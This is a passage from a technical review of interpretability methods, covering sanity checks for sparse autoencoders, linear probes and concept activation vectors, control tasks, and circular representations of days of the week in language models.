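The name "the word 'serve'" can be correct for such a feature, but the baseline counts against concluding that the feature reveals something the network learned. To support that conclusion, the researcher needs to show that the feature does more than recognise one word, for example, that it responds to tennis headlines that share no distinctive words.

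Heap and colleagues used the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens as a rough measure of how abstract the feature is. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones, where features responded to one or a few tokens. The measure is only a proxy for abstraction, because a feature that responds to a haphazard mixture of tokens also has high entropy, and the noise control had high entropy throughout.

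The gap in explanation scores was larger in the smaller models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. Other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Rare words already give language a sparse structure that resembles its meaning, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

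### Freezing part of an autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning. They mainly studied a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 features and three kinds of restriction:

- *Frozen decoder*: the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction is random and fixed, but the encoder learns which inputs activate it.
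- *Frozen encoder*: random, fixed directions determine how strongly inputs drive each feature, and training adjusts only the cut-offs and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position. The encoder learns freely.

The third version came from observing one autoencoder during ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance in the model's vectors, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

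In Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison, the frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 on explanations, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. The detailed results list 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. For each of 200 features, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which texts activated the feature, out of 50 that did and 50 random ones that didn't. The score is the model's accuracy, so guessing would give 0.50. Descriptions of frozen features included abstract themes such as future deadlines and the kindness of individuals.

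The table gives the other scores for one design, BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs. Sparse probing predicts a labelled attribute, such as sentiment or a person's profession, from the single best feature or the best five. Guessing scores 0.50 on this test too.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
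| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Different frozen versions score best on different tests. The frozen decoder reaches 0.69 on probing but does poorly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the fully trained autoencoder on editing and explanations but scores lower on probing. The fully trained autoencoder's advantage also grows when the probe can use five features.

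Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

An edit that changes nothing would still score about 0.50 on the editing test. The test transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with French. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving everything else. Such an edit would fail completely on the first and do almost perfectly on the second. In Llama, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and its features did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. In the later Gemma layer, fully trained autoencoders reached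 only 0.51, so similar scores from frozen ones there are little evidence that they edit well.

### What the frozen versions show

The frozen versions that score best on explanations and probing still learn their encoders. The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, so the names given to these features may be accurate even if the directions they add to the reconstruction are random. Features with random activation patterns do much worse on explanations, with only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scoring above 0.7. That is still enough to make 0.7 a poor pass mark, although some of those features probably do pick out a group of similar texts.

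The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the squared length free, so a feature's direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that any soft-frozen feature can reach a given true direction. But a feature can still partly align with a direction it can't reach. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and one-feature probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the success therefore doesn't require the decoder to move much.

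These results are direct evidence that a high score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found the network's own features. They are weaker evidence against any particular feature's name, and Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The explanation test used random inactive texts, and hard negatives might separate the trained and frozen versions more clearly.

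### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from known features, so they could check directly whether an autoencoder had found those features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and combined about 20 of them to make each vector. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and average number of active features per vector. A known feature's recovery score was its highest cosine similarity with any learned direction.

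When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

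The three weaker designs also did worse than TopK on *SynthSAEBench*, whose data is more structured. With 100 active features allowed, the average best cosine was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others, although all explained at least 84% of the variance. TopK's advantage did not carry over to the frozen comparison in Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are correct. The exact recovery rates are less informative about real language models, because nobody knows how many features those models contain, how often the features occur or how closely their directions overlap.

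### Labelled images and untrained autoencoders

Klotz and colleagues' label-matching scores were clearly lower for untrained autoencoders than for trained ones. This is compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' frozen results, because an untrained autoencoder has learned neither what activates a feature nor what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The closest counterpart in those experiments is the frozen encoder, which also scored lower than a fully trained autoencoder on explanations and probing.

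The results also depend on how researchers judge the features. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained autoencoders on four layers of the image encoder CLIP by looking at images from several levels of activation. Some trained features in two of the layers had clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues also used CLIP but scored features against labels. The two studies used different layers and images, so the method of judging may not explain the whole difference between their results. However, Zhou and colleagues also used labels to find a weakness that was not visible in the top-activating images.

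Testing a frozen-decoder autoencoder on Klotz and colleagues' labels and edited images would be a more direct comparison. If it scored as well as a fully trained autoencoder, training the encoder would be enough to produce features that respond to the labelled attributes. If it scored worse, learned decoder directions would help in a way that Korznikov and colleagues' explanation test largely misses.

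## Starting from a named attribute instead of a feature

To find out whether a network's vectors encode that a headline is about tennis, a researcher can take some headlines about tennis and some about other subjects, then look for a direction that separates the two groups. The researcher names the attribute before the search begins, so there is no need to find a feature that happens to mean "tennis", and the original axes don't need to have meanings of their own.

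### Fitting a direction to examples

The simplest method takes the difference between two averages:

*w* = (mean of *f(x)* over inputs with the attribute) − (mean of *f(x)* over inputs without it).

A new input's score is the dot product *w*·*f(x)*. Tennis headlines differ in tone, length and vocabulary, but differences unrelated to tennis largely cancel in the averages.

A linear probe learns *w* by predicting the labels. For a yes-or-no attribute, the usual probe is logistic regression, which turns the dot product into a probability:

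*p(x)* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·*f(x)* − *b*)).

Training adjusts *w* and the constant *b* to minimise −Σ[*y* log *p(x)* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p(x)*)], where *y* is 1 for inputs with the attribute and 0 for the rest. If the labels are amounts, such as ages, linear regression can predict them.

For word vectors, a few opposite words can replace the labelled examples. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, measured size along the line from "small" to "large". To depend less on any one pair, they used three words at each end ("small", "little" and "tiny"; "large", "big" and "huge") and averaged the nine differences between a large word and a small one. That average equals the mean of the large words minus the mean of the small words, so semantic projection is the difference in means with three examples on each side.

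Rotating the vectors doesn't affect these methods, although it can make every coordinate unreadable. In the 45-degree example, whose coordinates *u* and *v* each mix A and B, the two inputs with A average (1.06, 0.35), and the two without it average (0.35, −0.35). The difference is (0.71, 0.71), which gives the score

0.71*u* + 0.71*v* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 = *a*.

The score is 1 for both inputs with A and 0 for both without it, like the original coordinate. In general, the fitted direction rotates with the vectors, so every score stays the same. This also holds for logistic regression, unless training includes a penalty that depends on the axes, such as one on the sum of the absolute weights.

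### Predicting human ratings of words

Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors to test semantic projection on 52 combinations of a category and a scale, such as animals by danger. For each combination, 25 people rated every item from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47. The median agreement between raters, which limits how high this correlation can go, was 0.76.

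The correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Both ends of the line were necessary. When the researchers projected onto only the high end of each scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.18. With only the low end, it was 0. The vectors for "large" and "small" have much in common, since both are everyday adjectives, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

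Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, suspected that adjectives make poor endpoints because their meaning depends on the comparison. An ant is small for an animal but enormous next to an atom. So they drew the lines between objects of the same kind. The line for animal size ran from "bird", "rabbit" and "rat" to "lion", "giraffe" and "elephant", none of which were in the test. They collected ratings of ten animals and ten vehicles on 12 scales each.

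Lines between objects predicted the ratings better than lines between adjectives on 18 of the 24 scales and tied on five. Adjectives did best on the remaining scale, the danger of animals. For the size of animals, the correlation was 0.93 with objects and 0.56 with adjectives, using word vectors trained only on articles about nature. Vectors trained on 50 to 70 million words about nature or transport gave the best predictions on 13 scales and tied on nine, although the alternative was trained on all of Wikipedia, about two billion words.

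With only ten items per scale, the individual correlations are uncertain. A correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. A line's endpoints may also differ in more than the intended attribute. The line for vehicle size runs from words such as "skateboard" to words such as "spaceship", which also differ in cost and speed.

### Ordering images

In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) call an embedding rankable for an attribute if a single direction sorts all the images correctly by that attribute. To test how close embeddings come to this, they fitted a direction by linear regression on training images, then measured the Spearman correlation between test images' positions along it and their labels. They tested seven image encoders on nine datasets covering age, crowd size, three head angles, aesthetic quality and how recent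 a photograph is.

The table gives correlations averaged over the seven encoders for some of these datasets. The lower reference point is an untrained encoder. The last two columns give results for a small nonlinear network that reads the embedding and for an encoder retrained on the task.

| Attribute (dataset) | Untrained encoder | Single direction | Nonlinear network | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
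| Age (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Recency (Historical Color Images) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Head tilted sideways | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

For most attributes, a single direction recovered nearly everything the nonlinear network could. The exceptions were turning and sideways tilt. Encoders can learn both when retrained, so the original embeddings either lack the information or hold it in a form that neither method recovers. Scores also varied widely between encoders. On turning, DINOv2 reached 0.80, while the three CLIP encoders, which learn from images paired with text, reached 0.12 to 0.44. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an attribute ranks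 well if it varies a lot in the training data, but they did not test this.

A direction can need very few images. The researchers subtracted the embedding of an image at the low end of the scale from that of one at the high end:

*w* = (*f(x*<sub>high</sub>*)* − *f(x*<sub>low</sub>*)*) / ‖*f(x*<sub>high</sub>*)* − *f(x*<sub>low</sub>*)*‖.

On Adience, a single extreme pair gave an average correlation of about 0.75, while regression on a similarly small number of images with age labels gave a correlation near zero. Two faces picked at random may be close in age, so the difference between them mostly reflects other things, such as lighting or pose. With more than about 1,000 training images, regression on labelled images did better than the extreme pairs.

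Sonthalia and colleagues took the extreme images from the ends of the labelled training set, so a user who picks them by eye may get worse results. Directions also transferred imperfectly between face datasets. An age direction fitted on UTKFace had a correlation of 0.55 on Adience, compared with 0.91 for one fitted on Adience itself. A direction fitted on Adience had a correlation of 0.68 on UTKFace. For encoders that also accept text, the difference between two written descriptions can replace the images. The best of 100 pairs of descriptions reached 0.78 on Adience, compared with 0.92 for regression.

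These experiments test the degree claim directly, because the correlation covers the whole range of the attribute. They don't establish that the direction tracks only that attribute.

### Concept activation vectors

A direction can also help test whether the network's output depends on an attribute. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected photographs of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photographs. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept. In some of their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

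They then measured how a small step along *v* would change the network's score for a class, such as "zebra":

*S(x)* = ∇*h*<sub>zebra</sub>(*f(x)*)·*v*.

Here *f(x)* contains the layer's activations, and *h*<sub>zebra</sub> is the part of the network that turns them into a score for "zebra". The overall score, called TCAV, is the share of zebra photographs with *S(x)* > 0, no matter how far above 0 *S(x)* is. If a step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, TCAV is 0.80.

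Any set of photographs yields a vector, even if the photographs have no common theme. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the vector, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and used a *t*-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the test as comparing the concept's scores with those of random vectors. This comparison also shows what scores a meaningless concept gets in the same network.

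Passing the *t*-test doesn't mean the concept matters much. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, an average of 0.52 is highly significant. The runs also reuse the same concept photographs, so they don't show how much the result depends on the choice of photographs. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the vector as random because it varies with both the concept examples and the counterexamples.

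A classifier's weights can separate two groups well without pointing in the direction that activations move as the attribute increases. Suppose the first of two activations is *s* + *n* and the second is *n*, where *s* is the amount of striping and *n* is unrelated noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But more striping raises only the first activation, so the activation vector moves along (1, 0). If the zebra score has the gradient (1, 2), a step along (1, 0) raises it by 1, while a step along (1, −1) lowers it by 1, so using the classifier's direction gives the sensitivity the wrong sign. Because the noise is unrelated to striping, the difference between the group means gives the right direction, up to sampling error.

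*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found errors of this kind in a controlled experiment with artificial birds, whose relevant concepts were known. In the network VGG16, noise in the classifier's vector made the effect of "wing" look negative overall. The paper recommends vectors that follow how the activations change with the concept. In the experiment, these vectors located the concept precisely and gave the correct sign.

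Kim and colleagues also ranked new images by their similarity to a concept vector, as a researcher would to check any other feature. When they sorted photographs of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The ranking makes sense, but it shows that the vector reflects what chief executives wear in the example photographs.

### Probes and single sparse autoencoder features

If a sparse autoencoder has already isolated the right attribute, the feature for it should detect it well, perhaps better than a probe fitted to few or noisy labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

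For each task, they found the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two groups of training texts. They trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 of these features and compared it with five kinds of probe on the model's original vectors. They used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and then compared the two picks on test data.

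With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them among the available probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't improve results on average when there were few examples or the groups were unbalanced. For incorrect training labels, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.

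Some single features detected an attribute very well within the original collection. One separated texts about Italy from others with an AUROC of 0.99, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another had an AUROC of 0.99 for English sentences containing "living room", but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A researcher who tested it only in English would have given it too broad a name.

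Some features matched a label for the wrong reason. One distinguished ChatGPT text from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. Logistic regression had learned the same shortcut, which Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it was most active.

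In one case, a single feature did better than the probes. It responded to ungrammatical sentences, and some sentences it appeared to misclassify were mislabeled. On those sentences, it agreed with the corrected labels more often than the logistic regression probe did, probably because the wrong labels had shaped the probe's weights but not the feature, which the autoencoder had learned without labels.

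In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 500 concepts for each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. They had a language model write texts that express each concept, and fitted the directions to 144 examples per concept, half of which did not express the concept. The test included hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. Difference in means was among the best detectors, and sparse autoencoder features were not competitive.

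This comparison partly tests whether the features' descriptions are accurate. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of the autoencoder's features, and the other methods learned each concept from texts written to fit its description. If a description was wrong, the feature was tested on an attribute it had never tracked. The result still matters to anyone who chooses features by their published descriptions.

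*AxBench* also compared methods for steering, which means changing what a model writes. Autoencoders again fell behind difference in means, and prompting did best. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Its experiments use labels from Stack Exchange forums and the *AxBench* ratings. Success at steering wouldn't overturn the detection result from *AxBench*.

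### Unexpected and correlated attributes

Researchers can train a probe only for an attribute they have thought to label, so nobody would have trained one for final full stops before suspecting that they mattered. Ranking ordinary inputs by a probe's direction can still reveal that the probe relies on such a shortcut, as it did for Kantamneni and colleagues. This works because a fitted direction is itself a feature and can go through the same tests. But one probe gives only one direction, which may combine several shortcuts that an autoencoder could list separately.

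The difference in means can also mix the named attribute with others that often occur alongside it. Suppose a researcher collects headlines during a tax scandal in tennis, so that 80% of the tennis headlines mention tax but only 20% of the others do. With one coordinate for tennis and one for tax, the difference in means is (1, 0.6). This direction gives a score of 0.6 to headlines about tax alone, 1.0 to headlines about tennis alone, and 1.6 to headlines about both. A linear probe trained on enough examples of all four combinations can put all its weight on tennis. If every tennis headline in the training set mentions tax and no other headline does, no method can distinguish the two attributes using only those examples.

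Sonthalia and colleagues' directions contain mixtures of this kind. The direction for aesthetic quality fitted on AVA ranked one set of photographs by crowd size with a correlation of 0.49, slightly higher than its 0.45 for aesthetic quality in another collection. A direction for crowd size ranked the faces in Adience by age with a correlation of −0.39. Comparing the directions might not have revealed the problem, because the aesthetics direction and the one fitted to crowd size on the same photographs had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. Two almost perpendicular directions can rank a collection similarly if its images vary mainly in ways that affect their scores on both.

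Balancing the examples is the most direct remedy. Another, which Kim and colleagues suggest for related concepts, is to train the classifier on one concept against the other, such as brown hair against black hair, instead of against random counterexamples. The resulting direction leaves out much of what the two have in common. *Explaining Explainability* recommends checking whether the vectors for related concepts depend on each other in the expected way. It also warns that a concept vector may depend on where in an image the concept appears, and that vectors from different layers may not have the same effect.

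### Control tasks

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task from its training labels, using information that has little to do with the attribute. A linear probe on vectors with 4,096 coordinates can almost always fit any labels for 1,000 training inputs perfectly, even random ones, because there are more coordinates than inputs. Testing on held-out inputs can show that a probe has memorised individual examples, but not that it has memorised a label for each word, because the same words occur again in the test set.

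Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They studied whether word vectors from ELMo, an early language model, encode parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They define

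selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent. A hidden layer lets a probe learn nonlinear rules.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

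The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the vectors. The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps the probe memorise.

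*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that vectors can't contain information about a random task. Its own probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite. If a vector identifies its word, it also contains what a probe needs to predict any tag that depends only on the word. High control accuracy can therefore come from the vectors as well as from the probe, so low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself.

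For a continuous attribute, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values, trains the probe on them ten times, and calculates

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / average error on the shuffled task).

If a probe for age is off by 5 years on average and the shuffled version is off by 12.5, the reduction is 0.60. A negative value means the real probe did worse than the shuffled one.

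The best control depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover a correct result when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned something beyond position.

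### Attributes the network does not use

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the attribute. In the rotated example, suppose the later layers compute (*u* + *v*)/√2, which equals *a*. A probe can read B perfectly from (*u* − *v*)/√2, but moving an input along that direction doesn't change the output, because the gradient (0.71, 0.71) and the probe's direction (0.71, −0.71) have a dot product of zero.

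TCAV addresses this objection by measuring how the output responds, and steering addresses it by adding a multiple of *w* to the network's activations. But if the direction mixes tennis with tax, the effect may come from tax.

### Dimensions defined in advance

A researcher can build a new representation in which every dimension has a definition, instead of fitting directions to an existing vector. The oldest example counts how often each word in a vocabulary occurs. Newer versions have a language model answer thousands of yes-or-no questions about a text, with one dimension for each answer.

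*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) represents a text by its similarity to a set of anchor texts, with one anchor per dimension. An encoder turns the text and the anchors into vectors, and each dimension's value is the cosine similarity between the text's vector and that anchor's vector. To make the anchors as varied as possible, the researchers sampled them from 6.8 million sentences by repeatedly adding texts far from those already chosen.

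The table compares how well such representations predict human judgments of sentence similarity. The score is the Spearman correlation multiplied by 100, averaged over seven datasets.

| Representation | Dimensions | Meaning of one dimension | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | Occurrences of one word | 56.2 |
| Yes/no answers (QAEmb-MBQA) | 10,654 | Answer to one question | 65.2 |
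| Yes/no answers (CQG-MBQA) | 9,614 | Answer to one question | 77.6 |
| LDIR | 500 | Similarity to one text | 82.8 |
| The encoder LDIR uses | 1,024 | None defined | 85.9 |

LDIR loses only about three points here, but it loses more at finding relevant documents. Its average retrieval score was 46.7, compared with 56.2 for the encoder alone and 43.2 for BM25, a standard keyword search method.

A dimension can also have a definition without being a readable attribute. A headline may resemble the anchor "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" because it concerns tennis, London or a one-sided contest. The dimension is still a direction in the encoder's vector space, labelled with a text instead of a name. Wang, Shen and Huang acknowledge that similarity is less explicit than an answer to a question.

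A question such as "Is the text about tennis?" names its attribute directly. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strongly the attribute is present, and someone still has to check whether the model answers correctly. Representing a varied collection also takes thousands of questions, and the representation leaves out anything they don't cover.

A concept bottleneck applies the same idea inside a classifier. The network first predicts a fixed list of named attributes, such as bill shape and wing colour, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Each prediction may still carry information beyond the attribute it is named after. If the predictions are continuous, a value of 0.62 instead of 0.58 for "striped wing" can encode something else that helps the classifier.

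## Reading groups of features and whole representations

A coordinate, an autoencoder feature and a fitted direction each assign an input one number, but some attributes need more than one. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, so Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday.

### Seven days on a circle

A simple way to represent this cycle is to space the days evenly around a circle. With Monday as day 0, day *k* is at (cos(360°*k*/7), sin(360°*k*/7)).

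| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Ranking the days by the first coordinate ties Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Ranking them by the second puts Wednesday and Tuesday at the top and Saturday and Sunday at the bottom. Someone who looks at both ends might name the second coordinate "midweek or weekend", but its ranking puts Monday between Thursday and Friday.

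Rotating the axes doesn't help. Along any direction, values rise around one half of the circle and fall around the other, so days from different halves end up next to each other in the ranking. A single direction can still detect one day, since only Monday is above 0.8 on the first coordinate, but that coordinate can't distinguish Sunday from Tuesday.

### Finding circles in language models

Two numbers can be active on the same inputs without forming a single feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into a mixture of parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example of the first kind, and a separate direction for each breed of dog is an example of the second.

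Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. For the first, they rotate the axes to find the least information that one coordinate gives about the other. For the second, they find the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. Points on a circle score well on both measures, because each coordinate restricts the other at every rotation and a line meets a circle at two points at most.

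To find candidates, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar decoder directions and reconstructed GPT-2's vectors from one group at a time. Days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two measures combined. The researchers had already picked out the circles by eye, and they found few other groups they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method fails to find them.

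They tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Adding two days corresponds to a turn of about 103 degrees on the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, compared with 7 expected from guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the calculation.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on a circle fitted to the prompts, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. In Mistral, the intervention also worked on the plane they had found through autoencoder features.

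This supports the use claim for a pair of numbers, although averaging the rest of the vector also disables any other route to the answer. The circle can therefore be sufficient even if the model normally relies on something else. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can represent a cyclic attribute on a circle that it doesn't use for the computation.

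### The space between the days

If the days of the week lie on a circle, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved the vector towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday.

Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute at most. An equally large step in a direction outside the circle's plane, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

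When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. These sentences therefore didn't fill the gaps between days either.

In natural text, the vectors for each day of the week were widely scattered. To separate the effect of the day from that of the preceding words, Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts ending in a day of the week, replaced that day with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters, which shows that the preceding words had mostly moved all seven days together.

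The seven positions in this model have names, but the evidence does not support naming the points between them. Gupta and colleagues did not test attributes that vary continuously, such as colour, so the result may not carry over to them.

### How sparse autoencoders divide up a shape

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders represent circles and other curved shapes, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three cases:

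- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of features is active on every day, and their activations together give the position on the circle. Reading one of them is like reading one coordinate.
- *Shattering*: each feature covers its own part of the circle, such as a single day. Its name can be accurate, but the list of names doesn't show the order of the days.
- *Dilution*: many features cover overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

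The researchers trained five designs of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, allowing 64 to 256 active features. For each attribute, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the features reconstructed the attribute's shape. The reconstruction kept improving long after the features outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution.

Individual features still responded selectively, some of them most strongly to a particular day. Most autoencoders also had some features that tracked the last digit of a year and others that tracked the decade. The labels "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s" might each describe a feature accurately, but identifying 1987 requires both features.

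Engels and colleagues had grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but features for different parts of a shape can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together, using a model from physics called the Ising model:

*p(s)* ∝ exp(Σ<sub>i<j</sub> *J*<sub>ij</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> *h*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>)

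Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The term *h*<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often the feature is active, and *J*<sub>ij</sub> accounts for its direct relationship with feature *j*. A positive *J*<sub>ij</sub> means the two tend to be active together, and a negative one means they exclude each other, as features for Monday and Tuesday would. A large value of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same group.

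In a test with three features each for days, colours and temperature, these values and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The test was small, but without labels the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of recovery unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

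Reading a group of features can show how an attribute's values relate to each other, which a single feature can't. The groups that Klotz and colleagues matched to labels lose this information because they only record whether any member is active. But reading a group doesn't give the researcher one ranked list to check, and it creates more ways to find a pattern by chance. Someone who looks through several planes in each of 1,000 groups should therefore run the same search on random groups.

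### Reading an input through all its active features

The same features can also help to interpret a single input. The researcher lists the descriptions of all the features active on that input and asks what they convey together, rather than asking what one feature means across many inputs.

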